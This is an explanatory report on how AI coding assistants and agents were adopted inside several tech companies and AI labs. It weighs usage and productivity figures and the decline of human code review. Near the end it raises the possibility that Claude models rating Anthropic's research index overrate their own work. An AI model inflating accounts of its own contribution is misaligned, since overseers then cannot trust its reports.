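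Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to over 4 hours, so 96 people are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also worked for Google and were evaluating their own team's tools. Engineers who already used AI in more parts of their work did not gain significantly more from it. This may be because the tools take little practice, but the sample is too small to tell.

#### More changes, but no less coding time

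Tabachnyk and colleagues estimated Transform Code's effect on everyday work by comparing about 36,000 developers who first used it during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not used it by December. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's output changed over the same months, so a constant difference between the groups does not distort the result. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%).

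The time that adopters spent actively coding each change did not fall significantly, which is surprising for a tool that writes code. Some of them may have started using the tool just as they entered a busy period of coding, and so would have submitted more changes anyway, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The gain was also largest in the first two months, which they suggest could be due to the tool's novelty.

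### What "share of code written by AI" counts

In October 2024 Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the figure was 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Each time, Google said that engineers had approved the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* found this approval more interesting than the 25%, because it meant that no AI code reached users without human review.

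Google's engineers had put the share at 50% in June 2024, four months before Pichai's 25%. The two numbers can both be right if they use different formulas. For completion, the share is

*a* / (*a* + *t* + *p*)

where *a* is the number of characters that engineers accepted from the AI, *t* is the number they typed and *p* is the number they pasted. Chandra and Tabachnyk left out *p*. Tabachnyk and colleagues calculated the share both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025 and got 28.7% with pasted text and 70.6% without it. Together, these imply that of every 100 characters of new code, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. (They ignored very large pastes.)

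Pichai's early figures probably included pasted text. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives Pichai's figure for 2025 as around 30%, close to the 28.7%. Under the other formula, he could have claimed about 70% a year before he announced 75%.

The later figures are harder to interpret because engineers had begun to use agents as well as completion. When an agent writes an entire change, nearly every character in it can count as AI-generated. When Pichai gave the 75% figure, he also announced a shift to "truly agentic workflows", in which engineers send off agents to do the work. The series therefore goes from measuring mainly completion to measuring completion and agents together, so fitting a single curve to it is a problem.

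No version of this share measures how many engineers use the tool. If ten engineers each add 1,000 characters a day, the share is 50% when five of them let AI write everything and the other five never use it. It is also 50% when all ten accept AI text for half of their code, though only in this case has the whole team adopted the tool.

The share doesn't measure productivity either. An engineer who accepts 750 characters she would otherwise have typed, and types the remaining 250, reaches 75% while producing the same code. She may have finished earlier, or she may have spent the time she saved checking suggestions. A model that adds long comments to everything would raise the share further. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" metric and use other data to measure productivity.

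By October 2026 Pichai had called the 75% figure "like meaningless" because AI now influenced all the code that Google's engineers touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He said that in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. Four weeks is also within the period when Transform Code's measured effect was largest.

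### CodeCompose at Meta

*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta rolled out CodeCompose, its own code completion tool, to its engineers over four weeks. Meta released it first for Python, then for Hack, C++ and Flow (a form of JavaScript), and then for the remaining languages. Within each group of languages, Meta turned the tool on for another 25% of developers at a time until everyone had it.

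CodeCompose made 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 developers, who accepted 22% of them. Accepted suggestions made up 8% of the code developers typed, excluding large pastes. The 16,000 are all the developers who saw at least one suggestion, which is an even weaker test than first use because they may have ignored it. One developer learned that CodeCompose existed only when it completed some code. Fewer than 1% turned it off, but that is also weak evidence of routine use, because a developer can leave the tool on and reject every suggestion.

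Murali and colleagues thought that engineers would lose faith in a tool that was often wrong and forget about one that rarely suggested anything. They tried to build trust in several ways:

- **Cleaner training data.** They trained the model only on code that engineers had changed within the past two years. They also removed outdated patterns and code that was not in production, such as experiments.
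- **More context.** The model saw the code after the cursor as well as the code before it, along with details such as the file's name.
- **Short, quick suggestions.** CodeCompose offered one line at a time. Engineers were happy to wait 300 to 500 milliseconds for a suggestion, but not longer than a second.
- **A gradual release.** The team could fix complaints from one group before the next group got the tool.

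Training on Meta's own code made a large difference. When the researchers hid lines in 20,000 of Meta's files, the public version of the model reproduced 14% to 23% of the hidden lines exactly, depending on the language. The version trained further on Meta's code reproduced 40% to 58%. However, a lot of the code at an AI lab is the experimental kind that Meta filtered out, so a lab may find it harder to make a model this familiar with its work.

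The researchers analysed comments from 70 engineers, of whom 91.5% were favourable, though they had chosen to post in a feedback forum. Several critics complained that CodeCompose competed with the older autocomplete, which suggested functions that really existed.

#### From one line to several

Multi-line suggestions caused more trouble. They pushed the engineer's existing code down the screen while she was reading it, and they took about two seconds to generate, by which time she had often typed something else. When Meta began releasing them in mid-June 2023, the number of suggestions each engineer saw dropped sharply. According to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), the team recovered by offering long suggestions only where they would not disrupt the code being written, adding a spinning symbol to show that one was coming, and cutting the typical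 wait from 2 seconds to 0.75 seconds. The team tested each speed improvement on 10% of engineers and then compared two halves of the workforce for a week.

The number of suggestions shown had almost returned to its earlier level by the end of August. Long suggestions were only 16% of those shown but provided 42% of the characters that engineers accepted. Meta also measured keystrokes saved, the number of accepted characters divided by the number the engineer typed. This rose from 9% to 13% with the new design, and then to 17% when Meta replaced the underlying model.

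### Meta's targets for 2025 and 2026

Meta's later figures are goals, not results, and they come from leaked internal documents that Business Insider reported on and other outlets summarised. According to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*, the targets differ from team to team. The main ones are:

| Who | Target |
|---|---|
| Engineers in the central product organisations | 55% of code changes "agent-assisted" (late 2025) |
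| Mid-level to senior engineers | 80% use AI tools |
| Creation organisation | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their committed code with AI (first half of 2026) |
| Scalable Machine Learning organisation | 50% to 80% of code AI-assisted (February 2026) |

Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes the 80% target as one for "tool adoption", not for the share of code that AI writes. The creation organisation's target covers both, and it is more informative than Google's single percentage because it sets a minimum number of heavy users. If all the organisation's engineers wrote the same amount of code, meeting the target would require AI to be involved in at least 49% of it (65% of 75%).

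A target like this can also inflate the usage it measures, because an engineer who needs to reach 75% can ask an AI tool for a one-line fix that she could have typed faster. The documents don't show that Meta met any of these goals, so they are evidence of how hard managers were pushing the tools, not of how widely engineers used them.

Meta's Scalable Machine Learning organisation works on AI models and infrastructure, so its work is the closest to an AI lab's. It had the loosest goal, and Meta was not tracking it with metrics, according to The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI native push for Meta* (2026). The most demanding goal came from the executive in charge of Meta's virtual-reality "metaverse" products, who wanted programmers to work five times as efficiently with AI. He told staff to "Think 5X, not 5%", according to 404 Media's *Meta tells workers building metaverse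 to use AI to go 5x faster*. Google's trial, by comparison, estimated that AI saved about a fifth of the time on one task.

### Months of uptake after years of work

Google's engineering and research teams collaborated for two years to produce its 2022 tool. Meta's team spent about a year on the model, the software around it and the measurements. Both companies also relied on earlier work. Google had curated detailed records of its engineers' work for many years, and Tabachnyk and Nikolov credit much of their model's quality to Google's shared code, which has to meet standards enforced through review. The review rule from Google's early days therefore helped produce good training data more than a decade later. Meta already had systems for releasing a tool to a random share of its engineers and comparing the results.

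After the rollout, Google's completion tool took about two more years to go from producing 3% of new code to producing as much as engineers typed. Engineers had the tool throughout, so lack of access does not explain the delay. Early versions made short suggestions that were too often wrong, and engineers accepted more as the suggestions improved.

Neither company has published how many engineers used completion regularly, for example on three or more days a week, so it is uncertain when use became routine. At Meta, everyone had access within four weeks. At Google, the share of code written with completion suggests that it was routine for many engineers by mid-2024, but a minority of heavy users could account for some of that share.

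When Meta changed the model behind CodeCompose, its engineers accepted more of the tool's code without having to do anything differently. An AI lab could expect the same for small suggestions when it puts a better model into an assistant its researchers already use. Code completion is much weaker evidence about assistants that run whole experiments, because an engineer can judge a line of code at a glance, while a researcher may need a day to find out whether an experiment was sound.

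## Coding agents at Microsoft and at two smaller software firms

Checking a coding agent's work takes longer than checking an autocompleted line, because the agent may change twenty files and somebody has to read the changes before they reach the product. Researchers have studied such tools at three companies: Microsoft, an unnamed software company whose technology chief set a target of doubling output, and 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy with 300 engineers. Most engineers at the two smaller companies came to use the tools. The gains came later, and at the company with the target they came with a steep fall in the share of changes that any person reviewed.

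### Who tried Copilot CLI

Microsoft's engineers had used GitHub Copilot in their editors for several years, for code completion and chat. In early 2026 many of them also got agents that run from the command line, the text window where engineers type instructions to a computer. These were Copilot CLI, from Microsoft-owned GitHub, and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used telemetry and staff records to follow tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April.

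To study who starts using an agent, the researchers looked only at Copilot CLI, because Microsoft had given Claude Code to some divisions and individuals and not to others. They left out engineers who had held a Claude Code licence and anyone who had opened Copilot CLI before 5 January. Everyone left in the sample could have tried the tool on the first day.

They then fitted a hazard model, which estimates the odds that an engineer who had not yet opened Copilot CLI would open it in a given week. The model compares engineers within the same week and the same broad division, so a holiday or a company-wide announcement doesn't distort the result. It relates the odds to the engineer's career stage, her years at Microsoft, how many pull requests she usually made, how often she had used the older Copilot, and how many of her colleagues had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days.

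The researchers also measured continued use, which they defined as using Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with an engineer's first use, or about half of the working days in that period. This is a clearer threshold for routine use than Google or Meta published for code completion, though two weeks is a short time to form a habit.

| Engineer's situation | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
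|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of skip-level peers (people under the same manager's manager) used the tool | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| Her own manager used it | 82% higher | 22% higher |
| At least a quarter of the people she traded code reviews with used it | 54% higher | Similar rise |
| She had used the older Copilot on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | 83% higher | 12% to 15% lower |
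| She made two or more pull requests a week | 34% higher | 31% higher |

Each row compares the engineer with someone who had no such colleagues, no earlier Copilot use or no recent pull requests. Engineers who already liked the older Copilot were quick to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

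Career stage mattered less. Compared with mid-level engineers, junior engineers had about 13% lower odds of trying the agents, and engineers one step above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. One developer surveyed thought the agents suited experienced people, who can break a job into pieces and judge the results.

The paper doesn't give the share of engineers who tried Copilot CLI or the share who kept using it, and neither can be calculated from odds alone. If an engineer whose skip-level peers don't use the tool has a 2% chance of opening it in any given week, odds that are 216% higher raise this to about 6%, and her chance of having tried it within 16 weeks rises from 28% to 63%. If her weekly chance starts at 0.2%, the same increase in odds raises her 16-week chance from 3% to 10%. Both scenarios fit the published figures, so the study provides no adoption curve or 10-to-90 time.

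### A 24% rise among volunteers

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers studied engineers who had used either tool in the week of 5 January and were already merging pull requests regularly. They forecast how many pull requests this group would have merged without the tools, using the output of colleagues who never used them and 15 months of earlier data on both groups. Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24.0% more than the forecast, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

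The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers analyzed the data as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no gain, so the early users had not already been pulling ahead.

These engineers still chose to start using an agent in the first week. Some may have had a project that suited an agent, and the October test can't detect a project that began in January. An engineer who tries an agent in April because her manager keeps mentioning it seems unlikely to gain as much. The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer and found 15% more merged pull requests in weeks with three days of use, and 50% more in weeks with five or more. But a week full of small, easy tasks is also a good week for using an agent, so they treat this pattern as an association.

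All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. They disclose this and say nobody explicitly pressured them. The affiliation matters most for their comparison of the two agents. Among engineers who used only one, merged pull requests rose 24.9% in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own product, and 11.4% in weeks when they used Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found this surprising because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for such work. They suggest engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks, or Microsoft may have tailored Copilot CLI to how its own engineers work.

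### Microsoft withdraws the more popular tool

Shortly after the study period ended, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose access to Claude Code. Public accounts mostly repeat reporting by The Verge. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, the company had opened Claude Code to thousands of employees in December 2025 and encouraged even designers and project managers to try it. The division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams then had until the end of June 2026 to move to Copilot CLI.

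Mint's *Microsoft turns its back on Claude Code* quotes a memo in which Rajesh Jha, who ran the division, told staff that Microsoft had offered both tools to compare them in real work. He added that Microsoft could work with GitHub to shape Copilot CLI to its own code and security needs. Unnamed sources also pointed to cost, since 30 June is the last day of Microsoft's financial year. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) contrasts the cancellations with the pressure that companies were putting on employees to use as much AI as possible.

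Microsoft moved developers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI, although many reportedly preferred Claude Code and Copilot CLI still lacked some of its features. The switch took a month or two from announcement to deadline, much less than the move of Windows to Git, because there was no code to migrate. Engineers could still use Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI. An AI lab could replace an assistant just as quickly if its researchers' skills carry over to the new one.

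### A target of doubling output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company emailed his engineering staff a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He would measure productivity in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial AI tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis, which makes this the most independent of the three studies.

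This paper reports the share of developers who used AI coding tools, which the Microsoft paper does not. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 (80%) used Claude Code or the AI code editor Cursor at some point. Another 36 never appeared in the usage logs but made at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored. Counting them brings the share to 86%.

The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers prefer an estimate of 1.46 times for AI's contribution, because the larger figure includes the effects of everything else that changed over the period.

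Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 42 after she starts using an agent, while a colleague who doesn't use one goes from 20 to 28. His output may have risen because the company simplified its release process, or because everyone was responding to the chief technology officer's email. Her output grew by a factor of 2.1 and his by a factor of 1.4, so the agent accounts for a factor of about 1.5 (2.1 ÷ 1.4). He et al. made this comparison month by month with difference-in-differences, the method that Google's researchers used for Transform Code. They then calculated the gain at the level of AI use that the company had reached by April 2026.

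The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not. The estimate of 1.46 could be too low because nearly everyone's AI use rose steeply in early 2026, and a comparison within each month leaves out the effect of that shared rise. It could also be too high, because developers who have more to build will use the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with developers who had not yet started, gave an average gain of 14% to 18% over the months after first use, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

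The target also gave developers a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into three. They don't seem to have done this much. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Fixes and new features both grew faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. These checks don't show that the added code was useful, and longer pull requests may partly reflect wordier code from the AI.

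### Practice, or better models

Developers' output rose about 12% when they first used an AI tool. The rest of the increase, roughly a further 31% under the preferred estimate, came as their use accumulated. Without the month-by-month comparison, a developer's output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after first use and about twice its earlier level after nine months.

Practice with the agent and improvements in the models could both explain the gain. The company's use of AI rose most steeply around the time Anthropic released three stronger models, between September 2025 and February 2026. If the better models caused most of the gain, a lab would get it soon after switching to a new model, as Meta did when it replaced the model behind its code completion tool. But if researchers need nine months of practice to get the full benefit of an assistant, the delay would be serious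 for a lab that replaces its assistant every few months, because they may always be partway through learning.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice by looking for a jump in output after each model release. As a check, they also looked for a jump in August 2025, when Anthropic had released nothing relevant, and found one as large as some of those that followed releases. Their method was therefore picking up the general trend at the company. They concluded that they couldn't isolate the effect of any model, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

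Developers' output also rose more with AI in newer code, by about 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones. The 12% rise was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The cause could be the programming language as much as the age, because the old core of the product dates from 2012 and uses Ruby, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. AI labs' experiment code is mostly recent and mostly in Python, so on this evidence it is closer to the newer repositories.

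The company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### Where the extra code went

By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many code reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests on average.

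| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with at least one written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests without a human reviewer grew faster than their percentage because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, roughly 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 it was producing about 310 in the same amount of time, and roughly 99 of them had no human reviewer.

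The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. People apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the remaining pull requests got a quick approval or only an automated review. Late in the period, the company formally began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The remaining human review also slowed down. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others of similar size from first human review to merge. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 114 hours from start to finish. That threshold was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The average recovered mainly because more changes bypassed the review queue.

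This company, which had a target based on the number of merges, let its pull requests through, while Bloomberg's engineers, who faced the same problem with AI-written migrations, let theirs wait. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to fix bugs after an AI-authored change than expected from how active they were overall. However, the researchers had no data on outages, defects reported by users or how hard the code had become to maintain. Those problems can take a year or more to show up, so it's too early to conclude that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

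A lab that adopts an AI research assistant should expect similar pressure, probably worse, because experiments are harder to check than ordinary code.

### 1mg's curve, and a problem with it

In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) give the only explicit adoption curve of the three studies. They work at 1mg, which built the tool they studied, DeputyDev. Its AI reviewer began commenting on pull requests in September 2024, and its coding assistant, which can answer questions or edit code directly, followed in March 2025.

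About 4% of engineers actively used the coding assistant in the first month. This rose to 83% by the sixth month and then settled at around 60%, perhaps because about a quarter of the people who tried it lost interest.

But the assistant arrived in March 2025 and the study ended in August, so the sixth month was the last one, and there was no later period in which use could have settled. The paper also doesn't define active use. Its chart of users goes up to 250 developers, which is 83% of 300, and in a July survey 84% of respondents said they had used the assistant in the previous three months. The 83% may therefore count people who had tried it recently, and the 60% may count regular users. If so, the difference between the two figures doesn't show a decline. Either way, the safest reading is that more than half of the engineers had tried the assistant within six months.

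Several problems held the tool back at 1mg at first. Suggestions took two to three seconds, which engineers found too slow, so 1mg had to cut the wait to under half a second, much as Meta had to shorten its delays. Engineers also needed more training than the company had planned. A feature that accepted the AI's suggestions automatically caused quality problems, and 1mg soon switched it off.

Kumar and colleagues compared the 30 heaviest users with the 30 lightest. After adoption, the heavy users shipped 61% more lines of code and the light users 11% fewer. The researchers write that they matched the two groups on past output, but before adoption the light users had shipped about 253,000 lines and the heavy users about 169,000. The light users may have been busy engineers who saw no need for help, and part of the change may be both groups moving back toward their usual output.

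At 1mg, the time pull requests spent in review fell by about 30%, while at the company with the target it rose. People at 1mg still looked at each change before it was merged, and AI wrote perhaps 40% of the code by August 2025, compared with 90% of pull requests at the other company. But the 30% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the AI reviewer was already running in the "before" period. The drop may mean only that 1mg had not yet produced enough AI-written code to overload its reviewers.

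### Orders and examples

Output barely changed when the chief technology officer emailed his target. He et al. estimate that the rise associated with the mandate itself, apart from each developer's use of AI, was at most about 10%, and in one version of the calculation it disappeared. But many developers began using AI in the following months, and the target may well have prompted them. Claude Code's usage logs also begin in July 2025, a month after the email, so the tool and the target arrived almost together, and it's impossible to tell from one company's records which mattered more. Even with a public target and unlimited use, between 14% and 20% of developers never adopted the tools.

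At Microsoft, the engineers most likely to try Copilot CLI were those whose colleagues already used it, so example seems to have been more effective than orders. Murphy-Hill and co-authors call adoption "substantially social" and advise companies to make employees' use of the tools visible. They concede that similar people tend to work together, so a team of enthusiasts may adopt a tool at the same time without influencing one another.

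Some of what looks like peer influence at Microsoft may be the result of a local mandate that no one recorded. If engineers mainly learned about the tool by watching each other work, the people they exchange code reviews with should matter most. But those people raised the odds of first use by 54%, while people who merely shared the same senior manager raised them by 216%. A senior manager who tells forty people to try Copilot CLI would produce this pattern. The model adjusts for broad divisions, which are much larger than one manager's group, so it wouldn't remove such an effect.

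Kumar and colleagues credit enthusiasts within teams at 1mg with speeding up adoption, but they didn't measure the effect. Google's testing volunteers had reached a similar view two decades earlier, when they decided not to ask for a mandate.

The evidence on continued use is better. At Microsoft, colleagues and managers had much less influence on whether engineers kept using agents than on whether they first tried them. How much code an engineer already wrote mattered about as much for both. So a target or an enthusiastic colleague can probably get most people to try an agent within a few months, but after that it has to be useful for their work. Research labs have many enthusiasts, so they are unlikely to have much trouble getting people to try agents.

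A company that mandates a tool, rather than letting it spread by colleagues' example, has to choose something to count, and that count can miss problems. The chief technology officer chose merged pull requests. In April 2026 that number doubled on schedule, with no indication that nobody had reviewed about a third of the changes.

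## AI research assistants inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic make the coding agents that their own researchers use, so staff can work with new models before customers do. Both companies published usage figures in 2026. At OpenAI, the typical researcher went from modest use of agents to daily use in under eight months. At Anthropic, the share of production code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. There is much less evidence that research itself got faster, and most of it concerns Anthropic.

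Almost every number is self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### OpenAI's switch to Codex

OpenAI separately measures how much its staff use Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT, its chatbot, by counting tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or writes. The timeline below combines two OpenAI posts, *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026), which covers the whole company, and *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers its research organisation.

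| Date | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Through August 2025 | The average worker spends under 10% of tokens on Codex |
| December 2025 | The average engineer now does most of her AI work in Codex |
| January 2026 | The median researcher makes only modest use of agents |
| About April 2026 | Legal, finance and recruiting staff switch to Codex as their main AI tool |
| June 2026 | Median use in research is 56 times its November 2025 level |
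| Mid-August 2026 | Agents in the research organisation run for 3.1 workdays per human workday |

OpenAI staff could use Codex for months before most of them used it much. OpenAI links the later growth to stronger models and new features, which fits the history of code completion at Google. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters switched about four months after the engineers, but much faster once they started.

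Researchers seem to have started later than engineers, since the median researcher was still using agents lightly in January. That low starting point helps to explain the 56-fold rise among researchers, or a doubling about every five weeks. Over the same period, median use rose 27-fold in engineering, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. These multiples combine ChatGPT and Codex use. They cover only people who were already using AI, so they measure how much more heavily people used the tools, not how many started using them.

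OpenAI also reports that the average worker generates more than 85% of her output tokens with Codex, and that Codex accounts for 99.8% of output tokens generated inside the company. Both figures can be true because a few people generate far more tokens than the rest. For example, if nine people each generate 1,000 tokens a day, 85% of them with Codex, and a tenth person generates a million, 99.9% of them with Codex, the average person's share is about 86%, but Codex accounts for 99.8% of the group's tokens. By June, OpenAI's heaviest 1% of daily users were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread across several agents at once.

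OpenAI says that by mid-August, a little over a year after Codex became available, its median researcher was using agents daily, which implies that at least half the research organisation was doing so. This is the nearest thing to a date for routine use in either post, as neither gives the share of researchers who use agents on, say, three days a week.

It was also expensive. The median researcher's daily use would have cost a customer more than $600, and daily use at the 90th percentile would have cost more than $7,000. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to about $12,600 a month, roughly fifteen times what the customer-support company with the doubling target spent per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. OpenAI pays only its own running costs, but the chips that run its researchers' agents can't serve customers at the same time.

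### Who steers the agents

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much work they complete, though *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it may sound like three additional researchers for every real one. If 100 people in the research organisation each work an eight-hour day, their agents run for about 2,480 hours in total. An hour counts whether the agent solved the problem or pursued a bad idea, and ten agents trying the same fix count ten times. The figure can also understate the agents' work, because an agent may finish in an hour something that would take a person all day. Running time still grew fast, since the agents' total was below the human total before June.

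OpenAI also uses "researcher" loosely, to mean everyone in its research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Some of the growth may therefore come from ordinary engineering.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of rescue work, so we can't tell from this how much of the researcher's time the agent saved. The success rates also leave out sessions whose outcome was unclear, so they would overstate the agents' success if those sessions were mostly failures.

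In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The definition allows a researcher to correct the agent several times during a task, so the intervention figures don't contradict the claim, but they do make it more modest than the name suggests. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

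OpenAI sorted the agents' output to find out what researchers were delegating. It used a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. In January most of the output was code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of the output.

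Tokens are a poor way to measure planning, though. A decision to abandon an experiment takes one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

Some teams have begun to reorganise around the agents. Several used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team dropped the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead. The change is small, but it is the closest thing in either lab's record to absorption, in which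 people change how they work because of the tool.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI points out that it also had much more computing power by then. Researchers with more computing power can run more experiments with or without an agent.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's figures for code cover a longer period. Until early 2025 its engineers mostly used Claude as a chatbot and copied short pieces of code into their editors. In February 2025 the company released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before that release and more than 80% in May 2026.

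Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Its records miss some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code generated by ordinary programs, so people typed less than 20% of the lines. Google's early figures for code completion counted characters that engineers accepted in their editors, so the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

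The measured 80% leaves out scripts and experimental code, so it describes Anthropic's engineering better than its research. Anthropic's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more when they include that code. The measured figure also has little room left to rise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote only that Claude produced a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

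The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

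Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

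Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the customer-support company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human reviewers and caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. It would still have missed the other two-thirds, which is a reason to be careful about letting it replace people.

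### The share of research that Claude leads

In a post of 17 September 2026, Anthropic presented an index meant to measure research more closely than lines of code do. The index rates the company's AI research and development work by how it is divided between Claude and people. At the "lead" level, Claude leads the work and people supervise. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company released the figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) noted that none of the work was fully autonomous.

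Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models make the ratings. A model may overrate its own work or that of a related model, or overlook contributions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. If the rating models improved between February and August, that could explain part of the change.

An index with a cut-off can also exaggerate a change. Suppose raters counted a task as led by Claude once Claude did two-thirds of it. If Claude's share of the work in 100 similar tasks grew from 60% to 70%, the index would jump from zero to 100, though the researchers would notice only a modest difference. Anthropic's tasks presumably vary more than that, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the kind that occurs when many tasks cross the cut-off at about the same time.

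The index also depends on the weight given to each kind of work. Writing evaluation code might take a team months, while choosing the design of the next training run takes a few meetings and matters more to the result.

Claude's uneven abilities help explain why it might lead some kinds of work and not others. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The goal and the way to check it are fixed in advance, so the test measures how well Claude carries out an experiment that someone else has defined.

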